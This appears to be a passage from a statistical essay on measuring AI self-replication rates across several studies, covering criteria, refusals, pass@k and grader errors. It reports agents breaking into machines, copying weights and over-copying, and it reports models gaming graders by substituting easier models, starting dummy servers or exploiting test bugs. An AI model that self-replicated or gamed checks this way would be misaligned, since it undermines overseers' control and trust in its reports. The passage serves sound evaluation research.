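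The binomial interval is roughly right for the rate of 29/36 as an average over these seven framings, but the rate may be a much less precise estimate for prompts of this kind in general. The table shows how the interval changes with the assumed value of ρ. Each interval comes from the Wilson formula with the effective sample size, assuming the compliant runs are spread evenly over the framings.

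| Assumed ρ | Effective size of 320 trials in clusters of ten | Effective size of 36 runs over seven framings | 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320 | 36 | 65% to 90% |
| 0.1 | 168 | 25 | 62% to 91% |
| 0.2 | 114 | 20 | 59% to 92% |
| 0.5 | 58 | 12 | 52% to 94% |
| 1 | 32 | 7 | 44% to 96% |

The adjusted intervals are approximate, especially in the lower rows, because seven framings are a small sample of possible prompts. But the finding that Claude Opus 4.6 greatly outperforms Claude Opus 4 still holds after accounting for clustering by prompt, because both models worked under the same framings and the gap is 75 points.

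A pooled rate can still hide different patterns. Claude Opus 4.6 might have succeeded about 80% of the time under every framing, or it might have succeeded in all 29 runs across six framings and failed in all seven runs under the last. In the second case, the pooled rate of 81% would not describe any of the framings. A team that repeated the test with a single framing would get either 100% or 0%, and neither result would mean that the original measurement was wrong.

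Pooling can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models both replicate in 60% of compliant runs under one framing and 20% under another. The first has 18 compliant runs under each, so its pooled rate is 40%. The second often refuses under the easier framing and has six compliant runs there and 30 under the other, so its pooled rate is 27%. The models are equally capable, and the difference comes entirely from the mix of framings. This could affect Air and colleagues' comparisons, because Claude Opus 4 refused none of its 36 runs while GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82. A table of successes and compliant runs for each model and framing would show whether it did.

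Their paper does give separate figures for the last prompt variant. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced a working copy in 2 of 32 runs (6%) with that variant, compared with 9 of 47 (19%) with the standard ones. The paper calls these rates close, although the second is about three times the first. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.18, Fisher's exact test), but samples this small could easily miss a real effect.

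### Hierarchical models

A team that wants both an overall rate and separate rates for each prompt can use a hierarchical model. Suppose an agent attempts a replication task under four prompts, with ten trials each, and succeeds 8, 7, 6 and 3 times. Pooling the trials gives every prompt a rate of 60%, which ignores the differences between prompts. Estimating each prompt separately gives rates of 80%, 70%, 60% and 30%, which treats chance variation as real differences.

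A hierarchical model is a compromise between the two. It assumes that the true rates of the prompts vary around a common average, and it uses the data to estimate how much they vary. In the beta-binomial version, the true rates follow a Beta(a, b) distribution, whose mean is a/(a + b). Here a = 6 and b = 4 fit the results well. The estimate for a prompt with k successes is then

(k + 6)/(10 + 6 + 4)

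which gives 70%, 65%, 60% and 45%. Each estimate moves halfway towards the average of 60%, an adjustment called partial pooling. With more trials per prompt, the estimates would move less.

In this model, ρ equals 1/(a + b + 1), or 0.09. The design effect is therefore 1.8, so the 40 trials are worth about 22 independent ones. If all 40 were independent, the interval for the average rate over prompts of this kind would run from 45% to 74%. Adjusting for the design effect widens it to between 40% and 77%. The rate for a single new prompt is much less certain, and the middle 95% of the Beta(6, 4) distribution runs from 30% to 86%. Even this range is too narrow, because it treats a and b as known when four prompts are too few to determine them well. A full Bayesian analysis includes the uncertainty about a and b, but as *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics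 in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) points out, it has no exact formula, so researchers have to compute it numerically.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) provide software for such models in *HiBayES*, a paper from AISI. They designed the software partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, which are common when a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars. Their models can include several levels at once, such as repeated trials within tasks and tasks within domains, and can separately estimate the effect of a scaffold or a prompt.

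*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* recommends a closely related method, the generalized linear mixed model. In tests on 22 language models, this method often gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did. It can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. According to NIST, a group of models averaged about 83% on both a set of problems about tables and a set about logical fallacies. On the table problems, their results varied less when they repeated a question but more from one question to another.

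These methods depend on assumptions about how rates vary, and in small samples the choice of prior can affect the answer. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that hierarchical Bayesian models gave the most stable estimates on an agent benchmark as the amount of data changed. Simpler methods that ignored the clusters could produce false differences between AI models. The comparison was run by researchers who promote the software it used, HiBayES, so a test by another group would be useful. For replication rates, a hierarchical model would make good use of the data from the seven framings, but it can't compensate for having only one task.

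### Does replication improve with general capability?

In the March 2025 study, Pan and colleagues compared the replication rates of their 32 systems with the underlying models' scores on LiveBench, a public test of general ability. The correlation (r) was 0.694, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. They call this relationship strong and conclude that replication ability grows as models become more capable.

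The sample size for this correlation is 32 systems, not 320 trials. The standard formula, which treats the 32 as independent, gives a 95% interval for r of 0.46 to 0.84. But the models come from nine families, and seven of the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. Models in one family often share training data and methods, which may affect both their general ability and their skill at replication. If each family counted as only one independent data point, the interval would be 0.06 to 0.93. The effective sample size is probably between nine and 32, though even nine may be too high, because one of the two DeepSeek models in the sample is a version of a Llama model and the other is a version of a Qwen model.

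Each system had few trials, so random error in the replication rates probably makes the observed correlation of 0.694 lower than the correlation with the true rates. If 80% of the variance in the observed rates reflected real differences between systems, for example, the correlation with the true rates would be about 0.78.

A more serious problem is that the larger models had longer time limits, which the researchers set mainly by how long the files took to transfer. Larger models also tend to score higher on general tests, so the extra time could explain some of the correlation. Comparing models of the same size and family avoids this problem. Llama-3.3-70B passed 32% more milestones on average than the older Llama-3.1-70B, which supports the researchers' conclusion, but this is a single comparison based on ten trials of each model.

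The data are too weak to support the paper's finer claims. The paper reports that replication appears only above a LiveBench score of 39, but ten failed trials can't rule out occasional success by weaker models. It also ranks the skills most closely related to replication. Its results section puts language (r = 0.709) and coding (r = 0.695) first, but its introduction names reasoning, language and instruction following. With 32 related models, a difference of 0.014 between two correlations is far too small to rank one skill above another.

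## What must happen for a trial to count as a success?

The calculations so far assume that the number of successes is known, but researchers' criteria differ so much that the same run could be a success in one study and a failure in another. The strictest criterion comes from evolutionary biology, where offspring matter only if they can also reproduce. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) applies it to very small language models that write the code and data for training their own successors. The table lists the criteria from weakest to strictest.

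| What must happen | Study | In the researchers' words | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent copies its own program file | *SOCK*, easiest task | "duplicate its own code or binary into the current working directory" | Whether the copy runs |
| A command creates another instance of a service | Zhang and colleagues | "successfully initiating the creation of at least one new instance" | Whether the agent could install a copy itself |
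| A copied model answers a query | Air and colleagues | "the replica responds to inference requests" | Whether the copy can act as an agent |
| The model server and the agent program both run and respond | Pan and colleagues, March 2025 | "run on the device and are responsive to incoming queries" | Whether the copy is as capable as the original, and how long it survives |
| The copy makes a further working copy | Hintze | "viable children, which in turn produced viable grandchildren" | How long the copies keep running |

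### What the criteria leave out

*SOCK* defines self-replication as creating a running copy that persists, yet an agent can pass all five of its tasks without producing such a copy. The tasks are to copy a program file within a folder, start a process, keep a process running in the background, schedule a program to restart, and copy a program file to a neighbouring container. A harmless script is enough for the tasks that require something to run, and the copied files never have to run. By default, the containers have only about one gigabyte of disk space, far too little for the weights of the models in the study. The 65% success rate therefore reflects basic file and process management. However, unlike the other criteria, *SOCK* does cover persistence, which it scores on a separate scale.

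Zhang and colleagues define self-replication as copying the model's weights, code and runtime environment without human supervision. In their workload task, the agent only has to issue a scaling command, and the cluster's management software does the copying. A success shows that the agent chose to replicate and knew how to request it, but not that it could transfer and install a model without that software. The criterion therefore suits a study of propensity but is a poor test of ability. A stricter milestone in the same task requires at least three running instances and a return to normal load. Llama-3.1-70B created an instance in seven of ten trials but reached this milestone in only four.

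A system can rely on outside help and still count as a self-replicator. Hintze points out that viruses depend on their host's machinery, and that even the classic self-reproducing automata relied on the rules of the space they operated in. But readers need to know which steps the agent carried out and which the environment did for it.

Air and colleagues count a trial as a success when the copied model answers a query, so the agent must get a model server working on the target machine. They instructed the Claude and GPT agents to do more, including setting up a working scaffold. The criterion doesn't require this, so a run could succeed even if the copied model has no tools for acting. When the run is part of a chain of copies, the final milestone also includes launching the next agent. The instructions for the smaller Qwen models included this step, so Qwen3.6-27B may have met a stricter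 condition in its 16 successes than GPT-5.4 did in its 12.

For a trial to count as a success, Pan and colleagues require the copy to include both parts of an agent, the model server and the agent program. They also require the copy to have the same functionality as the original, but its reply to the tester's greeting can't establish this, since a much weaker model could also reply.

The copies ran on weaker hardware. The original container had seven graphics processors, while the new one had a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Mistral-Large-2411 has 123 billion parameters, which take up about 246 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, so its copy must have run in compressed form or partly from slower memory. If the original ran uncompressed, the copy was probably slower or somewhat less accurate, and a greeting would not have shown the difference.

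A greeting also doesn't prove that the copy is independent. The new agent program would still reply if it sent its queries to the original's model server. This is unlikely because the scaffold is designed to call a local server, but the tester could rule it out by switching off the original first. In December 2024, Pan and colleagues defined a successful replica as one that stays alive after the replication. But each trial in the March 2025 tests ended once the copy met the criterion, so a copy that would have crashed ten minutes later still counted.

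A copy that can make a further copy has everything essential for replication. In one experiment, Hintze followed a model with about 1.2 million parameters for three generations and drew 20 offspring from each. Of the 60 offspring, 43 were exact copies of their parent, and the other 17 contained errors that stopped them from reproducing. The success rate is 100% if every offspring counts, but 72% if only exact copies do. Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies, but scored this separately from their main rates.

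Air and colleagues use a weaker success criterion than Pan and colleagues, but their task was harder in one respect. Their agents first had to break into the target machine, whereas Pan and colleagues supplied the credentials. The difference between the 33% rate in one study and the 70% rate in the other therefore reflects the task as well as the criterion and the models.

### One set of runs, several rates

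Air and colleagues recorded milestones in every run, so readers can recalculate their results under other criteria. The table covers the compliant runs against the first target.

| Model | Compliant runs | Gained control of the target | Copied the weights | Started a model server | Had a responding copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 (100%) | 8 (22%) | 4 (11%) | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 (100%) | 32 (86%) | 26 (70%) | 6 (16%) |
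| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 (97%) | 35 (97%) | 34 (94%) | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 45 (96%) | 20 (43%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 77 (91%) | 22 (26%) | 1 (1%) | 0 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 34 (94%) | 29 (81%) | 12 (33%) | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 30 (64%) | 9 (19%) | 9 (19%) | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 (58%) | 27 (56%) | 16 (33%) | 16 (33%) |

For Claude Opus 4.5, the same 37 runs give a success rate of 100%, 86%, 70% or 16%, depending on which milestone counts as success. Most of the drop comes at the last milestone, because 20 of the 26 servers it started never produced an answer. A server can crash while loading the model, or the run can end before loading finishes, and the milestone counts do not distinguish between these cases.

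The choice of milestone also changes the ranking of models. GPT-5.4 is slightly behind Opus 4.5 on copied weights (29/36 against 32/37), far behind on started servers (12/36 against 26/37) and ahead on responding copies (12/36 against 6/37). Its lead on responding copies is within sampling error (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.11; 95% interval for the difference, −3 to 36 percentage points), but the difference in started servers is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). GPT-5.4 therefore ranks higher on the headline criterion, responding copies, even though the only clear difference between the two models after they gained control of the target favours Opus 4.5.

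The definition of success also affects when the Claude models appear to have improved. Most of their gain came between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 when counting responding copies, but one version earlier when counting started servers, where the rate rose from 11% to 70%.

A success rate also depends on its denominator. In their appendix, Air and colleagues give the successes at each milestone as a share of the runs that reached the previous one. GPT-5.4 scores 12/12, or 100%, on the final milestone, because every server it started also answered. Opus 4.5 scores 6/26, or 23%. These rates help to show where runs fail, but they leave out every run that had already failed. GPT-5.1's rate for finding the model files exceeds 100%, because it found them in 78 runs but gained control of the target in only 77. This can happen because an agent can find the files on its own machine before it breaks in.

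Milestones are particularly useful when the final rate is zero. Neither GPT-5 nor Qwen3.5-35B-A3B produced a responding copy, but GPT-5 copied the weights in 20 of 47 compliant runs, while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B didn't find the model files in any of its 25. Still, a team should choose its main criterion before it sees the results. Otherwise it could pick whichever of the eight milestones best supports its preferred conclusion.

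### Does a copy of another model count?

In these tests, only the Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT agents installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. Pan and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding commercial models. Zhang and colleagues included them, but each new instance contained only the agent program and its settings and still sent its queries to the company's servers. "Replication" by a Claude agent has therefore meant copying the agent program and its settings in one study and installing another company's model in another.

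Using substitute weights is reasonable because outside researchers could not otherwise test the most capable models on the whole sequence of steps. Transferring 119 gigabytes, installing the software and starting a server is much the same work whichever model the files contain, and earlier component tests used Mistral 7B and GPT-J in the same way. The substitute also makes the six commercial models easier to compare, because they all had to move the same files. Air and colleagues also wanted an upper limit on how well open-weight models will do as they approach the level of the commercial ones. An open-weight model as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 could copy itself, and Claude's results suggest how often it would succeed. The limit would no longer hold once open-weight models became more capable than Claude Opus 4.6.

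The case against this definition of success is that the test leaves out what may be the hardest step for a commercial model, obtaining its own weights. Air and colleagues acknowledge that a rogue frontier system would have to steal or recreate its weights and might need specialised equipment to run them. The copy is also a weaker agent than the original. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of its compliant runs, but the model it installed succeeded in only 19% of its own. Pan and colleagues require a copy to have the same functionality as the original, so none of Claude's 29 successes would count under their definition.

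In some successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public repository of models, instead of transferring them from its own machine. Air and colleagues saw this most often with Opus 4.6. They counted these runs as successes, although they describe the milestone as copying weights from the host machine to the target. The difference matters little for Qwen, whose weights are public, but Claude's weights are not, so Claude could not copy itself this way. Counting the downloads separately would show how much they contributed to the 81%.

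The results for the Qwen models, such as 9/47 and 16/48, are replication rates in the ordinary sense. Claude's 29/36 is the rate at which it broke into a prepared machine and installed a model that someone had supplied. That ability is worrying in itself, since a person could use such an agent to spread an open-weight model, but it is only part of what Claude would need to copy itself.

### Equal success rates, different numbers of copies

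A replication rate shows how often an agent made a copy, but not how many copies it made. Zhang and colleagues measure excess copying with an overuse rate:

overuse rate = trials with more copies than the task required ÷ all trials

In the workload task, three running instances were enough, so an agent that started with one had to add two. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both replicated in every trial, but Qwen's overuse rate was 100% and Claude's was 0%. Qwen created an average of 6.6 copies, while Claude created exactly two every time. Ten trials per model are plenty to establish this difference, because if the two models had the same true overuse rate, a split this extreme would occur in only about one in 90,000 such experiments.

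However, a model's overuse rate can change with the task. When an outside process was shutting the service down, Qwen's rate was 0% and Claude's was 90%.

The overuse rate counts a trial with one surplus copy the same as a trial with twenty. Zhang and colleagues therefore add up the copies from all trials to measure the scale of overuse. In the workload task, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both replicated in all ten trials and made too many copies in one. But DeepSeek-V3 created 20 copies in total and GPT-4o created 38. If GPT-4o created two copies in each of the other nine trials, it created about 20 in the trial where it made too many.

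The paper defines these totals in two ways. In the main text, a total includes every new copy, while in the appendix it includes only copies beyond the requirement. The workload results use the main text's definition, since Claude Sonnet 4 has a total of 20 with no overuse. The shutdown results seem to use the appendix's definition, since Qwen2.5-72B made at least one copy in eight of ten trials but has a total of zero. Readers therefore can't compare totals between the two tasks. The paper's tables also give conflicting overuse rates for Qwen3-32B in the shutdown task. One table lists 70% with step-by-step reasoning and 40% without, and the other lists the reverse.

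Combined scores can hide such details. Zhang and colleagues use these measures to calculate a risk score, which is 0.10 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.55 for GPT-4o, although the two models have the same replication and overuse rates. *SOCK* combines success with speed, detectability and resource use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash tie at 52.76 on this scale, although Claude passed two of the five tasks and Gemini Flash passed all five. Gemini 2.5 Pro also passed all five but scored 7.58, apparently because it was slow and used too many resources on two of them.

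A single copy on an unknown machine could be much harder to stop than extra copies on a managed cluster, where an operator can find and delete them, so more copies do not always mean more danger.

### False passes and cheating

A grader can also record a success that did not happen, as it did with GPT-4o and again with OpenAI's next generation of models. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), o1, o1-preview and o1-mini occasionally passed the automated grader on two of the main tasks, building an authenticated API proxy and setting up a server for Mistral 7B. OpenAI inspected every passing run by hand and found that the models had silently left major parts of the tasks undone. In several runs, they had replaced Mistral 7B with an easier model. OpenAI therefore did not count the tasks as passed.

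Replication tests are open to the same error. A server can label any model as Mistral 7B, so a grader that only looks for a sensible reply would accept a substitute. In a failed run from the December 2024 tests by Pan and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B started a dummy server in place of its own model. The researchers recognised the failure, but an automated check that accepted any reply might have counted the run as a success. To detect a substitute, a team can compare the files' checksums, which are short codes calculated from their contents. A few test questions would also show whether the copy performs as well as the original.

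Scoring errors affect low rates most. Suppose that p is the true rate, f is the share of failed runs that the grader passes, and m is the share of successful runs that it fails. The expected observed rate is then

observed rate = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f

and solving for p gives

p = (observed rate − f) ÷ (1 − f − m)

If a grader passed 5% of failed runs and made no other errors, an observed rate of 33% would mean a true rate of about 30%. An observed rate of 6%, like that of Claude Opus 4, would mean a true rate of less than 1%. The confidence intervals for these rates do not account for this error, and running more trials does not remove it. To estimate how often the grader passes failed runs and misses successes, a team has to check a sample of runs by hand, including runs that the grader failed. Checking only the passes, as OpenAI did, can lower the observed rate but cannot uncover successes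 that the grader missed.

Sometimes a model gets the required result by breaking the rules of the test. METR (2026) met this problem in June when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On its standard scaffold, it detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

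| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that provide the most information, so it was not a neutral compromise.

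The same choice arises in a replication test. Suppose an agent passes 12 of 36 trials, but in four of those 12 it installed a smaller model than the task required. Its replication rate is 33% if those four trials count as successes, 25% if the team discards them and 22% if they count as failures. Counting them as failures is reasonable, because the agent did not produce the required copy, but it may underestimate what the agent could have done without the shortcut. Reporting the three counts (eight valid successes, four substitutions and 24 other failures) lets readers calculate whichever rate they need.

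## Which trials are counted, and how many attempts are allowed?

After scoring its runs, a team has to decide which ones to count in the denominator. Refusals raise this problem for replication rates, as cheating did for METR's time horizon. In the study by Air and colleagues, 190 of the 618 runs against the first target ended in a refusal, and the headline rates cover only compliant runs.

### How refusals change the result

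The table gives each model's success rate under three ways of treating refusals. The last column is hypothetical and shows the highest possible rate, which assumes that every refused trial would have succeeded.

| Model | Refused runs | Refusals excluded | Refusals counted as failures | If every refused run had succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 77 of 124 (62%) | 9/47 (19%) | 9/124 (7%) | 86/124 (69%) |
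| GPT-5.4 | 46 of 82 (56%) | 12/36 (33%) | 12/82 (15%) | 58/82 (71%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 42 of 127 (33%) | 0/85 (0%) | 0/127 (0%) | 42/127 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11 of 59 (19%) | 16/48 (33%) | 16/59 (27%) | 27/59 (46%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 43 (14%) | 6/37 (16%) | 6/43 (14%) | 12/43 (28%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 of 40 (10%) | 29/36 (81%) | 29/40 (73%) | 33/40 (83%) |
| GPT-5 | 3 of 50 (6%) | 0/47 (0%) | 0/50 (0%) | 3/50 (6%) |
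| Claude Opus 4 | 0 of 36 (0%) | 2/36 (6%) | 2/36 (6%) | 2/36 (6%) |

The reported tie between Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 holds only among compliant runs. Over all runs, Qwen leads by 27% to 15%, although chance could explain the difference (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.09; 95% interval, −1 to 26 points). Counting all runs also changes the other comparisons between open and commercial models. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's lead over Claude Opus 4 shrinks from 14 points to two, and its lead over GPT-5 is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06 instead of 0.003).

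How refusals are counted can change which target looks easier. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused none of its 114 runs against a second target, and 327 of 421 runs in a third round. Excluding refusals, its success rates in the three rounds were 19%, 9% and 6%, so it did best against the first target. Counting refusals as failures changes the rates to 7%, 9% and 1%, which makes its result against the second target the best.

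### The case for each denominator

A team that wants to measure capability has good reason to exclude refusals. METR (2024) classifies ethical refusals as "spurious" failures because a small amount of further training would probably remove them. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so its refusals offer little protection against a determined user. However, METR advises evaluators to fix the cause of a spurious failure and run the task again, patch the failure and continue, or count the run as a success, rather than simply drop the run. METR describes its advice as informed guesswork that it had not yet tested in a full evaluation.

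Including refusals makes sense when the question is what a model does as released. Users of a commercial model cannot retrain it, so a refusal stops that attempt. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, counts refusals as failures in its success rate for Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and reports the refusal rate separately. But a rate over all runs describes behaviour only under the prompts the team used, so Air and colleagues' 15% for GPT-5.4 depends on their mix of prompt framings.

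Excluding refusals also creates a selection problem. Suppose c is the share of runs that comply, s is the success rate among them, and u is the rate that the refused runs would have achieved if the model had complied. The success rate without any refusals would then be

capability rate = c × s + (1 − c) × u

Nobody observes u, so its value has to be assumed. Excluding refusals assumes that u equals s, while the last column of the table sets u to 100%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the assumed value matters little, because any u gives a rate between 73% and 83%. For Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the rate could be anywhere from 7% to 69%, without accounting for sampling error. Values near either end are unlikely, but the reported 19% depends heavily on assuming that u equals s.

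Excluding refused runs could bias the measured capability in either direction. A model may be more likely to recognise the purpose of the task, and so refuse, in runs where it reasons carefully. Careful reasoning would also have helped it to succeed, so the measured capability would be too low. A model might also refuse only after it runs into difficulty, which would make the figure too high. For an open-weight model, a team could estimate u by training the model to comply and rerunning the prompts it had refused, though the extra training might also change the model's skill.

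Teams also need a rule for recognising refusals. *Beyond Success Rate* uses an automatic check that flags messages that contain no tool call but do contain typical phrases of apology, inability or policy. An honest report that a model could not finish a task might contain the same phrases. On Cybench, the check applies only to the last message of a failed run. On the BOTS v1 benchmark, it applies to every message, so a run can count as a refusal and still earn points. If a replication test excludes refusals, such a check could remove ordinary failures from the denominator and raise the rate.

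An agent can also refuse late in a run. In the Qwen runs, one agent broke into the target and then started a second agent to do the copying. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained control of the target in 30 runs but started the second agent in only 15. If the first agent had declined to continue in all of the other 15, excluding them as refusals would raise the success rate from 9/47 (19%) to 9/32 (28%).

### Timeouts and full context windows

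According to Air and colleagues, when a compliant run failed after the second agent had started, the cause was usually a full context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) or a transfer that timed out, "rather than capability limits". The milestone counts limit how much these failures could have lowered the reported rates.

Six of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's 15 runs with a second agent failed. Excluding those six would raise the model's success rate from 19% to 22%, and counting them as successes would raise it to 32%. For Qwen3.6-27B, 11 of 27 such runs failed. Excluding them would raise its rate from 33% to 43%, and counting them as successes would raise it to 56%. All 11 had already passed the milestone for copying the weights, so slow transfers probably didn't cause these failures.

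A full context window is a limitation of the agent, even if a better scaffold would avoid it. METR lists difficulty compressing the necessary information into the context as a "real" failure. It treats a scaffold that shortens its records too little as a tradeoff, because fixing it for one task may cause problems in another. The scaffold used by Pan and colleagues deletes the oldest messages when the context is full, so the run continues but the agent may forget what it learned. The same limitation would therefore cause an identifiable overflow in one study and an ordinary mistake in the other. Counting both kinds of run in the denominator treats the two studies alike.

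Timeouts are harder to classify, because the researchers choose the limit. Pan and colleagues compare theirs to the time before a human supervisor notices that the AI is escaping. On that reading, a copy that needs three hours has failed if the supervisor steps in after two. But the limit is based on transfer times, which depend on the test equipment as well as the agent. Their paper also describes the limit inconsistently, giving two hours to models with more than 70 billion parameters in one place and to those with more than 30 billion in another. Five of the 32 models fall between the two sizes, including Qwen2.5-32B, one of the two most successful.

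Time limits can have a large effect on results. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that timeouts caused more than half of all failed trials on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. With GPT-5.4, two scaffolds differed by 20 percentage points under the standard limit, but the gap closed when the agents had more time. They conclude that time and memory limits are part of what a benchmark measures, and propose that a known correct solution should fit within each limit with at least 50% to spare.

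A replication test can apply the same rule before the first trial. Transferring 119 gigabytes takes about 16 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second, but more than two and a half hours at a tenth of that speed. With a two-hour limit, any agent that copied the files over the slower connection would have a replication rate of 0%, regardless of the model's ability.

### Faults in the test equipment

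Some runs fail because of the test equipment, for instance when a server crashes or a company's API stops responding. Recent agent benchmarks largely agree on how to treat these failures. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on maintaining computer systems, repeats a trial if setup fails before the agent begins. Once the agent has started, timeouts and any damage it causes count towards the result, so that it can't get another attempt by breaking its own environment. This rule suits replication tests well, because the agent may itself have caused a crash. Pan and colleagues saw agents terminate conflicting processes and delete files to free disk space.

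Studies can have many faulty runs. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which measures how well agents speed up existing programs, scored 768 runs of its main eight agents and left another 349 unscored because of API failures, cancellations and other faults. Where an agent had more than three valid runs on a task, only the three most recent counted. A fixed rule like this stops researchers from choosing the runs with the best results. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports a useful measure called coverage, the number of scored runs divided by the number planned. Coverage in its supplementary experiments was 99.5% (2,062 of 2,073 runs).

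Losing many trials to faults can bias a success rate even if the faults have nothing to do with the agent, because longer trials are more likely to be interrupted. Suppose half of all trials would succeed after 45 minutes, the rest would run until they fail at a two-hour limit, and faults stop 20% of running trials each hour. The faults then remove 15% of the would-be successes and 36% of the would-be failures, so the success rate among the remaining trials is 57% instead of 50%. Resuming the interrupted trials from where they stopped fixes this, but restarting them from the beginning doesn't, because the longer ones are again more likely to be interrupted.

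*ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on training agents, allows a repeat only after an infrastructure fault and keeps every repeat in the record. Refusals and exhausted budgets count as failures. If a task stays unavailable, the evaluation is marked incomplete, so the researchers cannot improve the score by dropping that task.

Without such rules, the decision rests on the researchers' judgement. METR warns that they should not use exclusions or repeats to lower a score, since a developer may want its model to look safe. A team that wants a striking result has an incentive to raise the score, and METR's guide to autonomy evaluations notes that treating too many failures as spurious leads researchers to overestimate capability.

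### The chance of at least one success

A system that usually fails may still succeed if it can try again. The measure for this is pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. For independent attempts with a true rate of p, it is one minus the chance that all of them fail:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a system has a 6.7% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.933^10, or about 50%. A system can therefore meet RepliBench's threshold of 50% pass@10 while failing about 14 out of 15 attempts.

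Since p is unknown, a team has to estimate pass@k from its trials. Inserting the observed rate into the formula gives a biased result, as Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Their alternative starts from n attempts with c successes, where n is at least k:

1. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of the n attempts.
2. C(n − c, k) of these choices contain only failures.
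3. The remaining choices contain at least one success, and their share is the estimate:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

This estimator is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over repeated experiments. Any group of k attempts has probability (1 − p)^k of containing only failures, so the average share of all-failure groups is also (1 − p)^k. For two successes in 20 attempts and k = 10, the estimate is 1 − 43,758/184,756, or 76%. The simple formula gives 65% when p is set to the observed rate of 10%.

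The table shows the estimator's results for compliant runs from Air and colleagues. The last column gives the estimated chance that all ten attempts succeed, C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k).

| Model | Successes / compliant runs | One attempt | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2/36 | 6% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6/37 | 16% | 87% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9/47 | 19% | 91% | 0% |
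| GPT-5.4 | 12/36 | 33% | 99% | below 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29/36 | 81% | 100% | 8% |

Pass@10 shows little of the progress from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 because both models score close to the maximum. It is also very imprecise when the single-attempt rate is low. For example, the Wilson interval for Opus 4's single-attempt rate is 2% to 18%, which corresponds to a pass@10 of 14% to 86%.

Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k assumes a perfect judge who picks the best of the k results. That is often unrealistic for code, since a user who receives ten programs may not know which one works. Replication doesn't need a judge, because one working copy is enough even if nobody identifies it. The formula also assumes that every attempt starts fresh, but outside a test, a failed attempt could alert an administrator, crash the target, or leave behind information that helps the next attempt.

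### What "11 of 32" counts

Pan and colleagues' main result, that 11 of 32 systems can replicate, is a form of pass@10. Each system had ten trials and scores 100% if at least one succeeded and 0% otherwise, which averages to 34% over the 32 systems. A system with one success therefore adds as much to the count as one with seven, although their single-attempt success rates are 10% and 70%.

Whether a weak system is counted depends partly on luck, since one with a true success rate of 10% is left out about 35% of the time. The table gives the chance of being counted for other rates and numbers of trials.

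| True rate | 5 trials | 10 trials | 50 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 64% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 99% |
| 30% | 83% | 97% | almost 100% |

More trials tend to raise the count, so such counts are comparable only if every system had the same number of attempts, as in this study.

Scoring errors accumulate in the same way. If a grader wrongly passed 1% of failed trials, a system that could never replicate would have about a 10% chance of at least one false success in ten trials. Pan and colleagues' testers checked the copies themselves, which makes false successes less likely, but researchers running a larger study with automated scoring should inspect every system that was counted because of a single success.

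### The chance that every attempt succeeds

A person who relies on an agent cares more about whether it works every time than about its best attempt. The probability that all k attempts succeed is usually written as pass^k. It equals p^k if attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p. In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) gave four current models eight attempts at each of 25 simulated banking tasks that involved a conversation with a bank employee.

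| Model | Average success rate | Tasks with at least one success in eight | Tasks with eight successes in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 72% | 8% |
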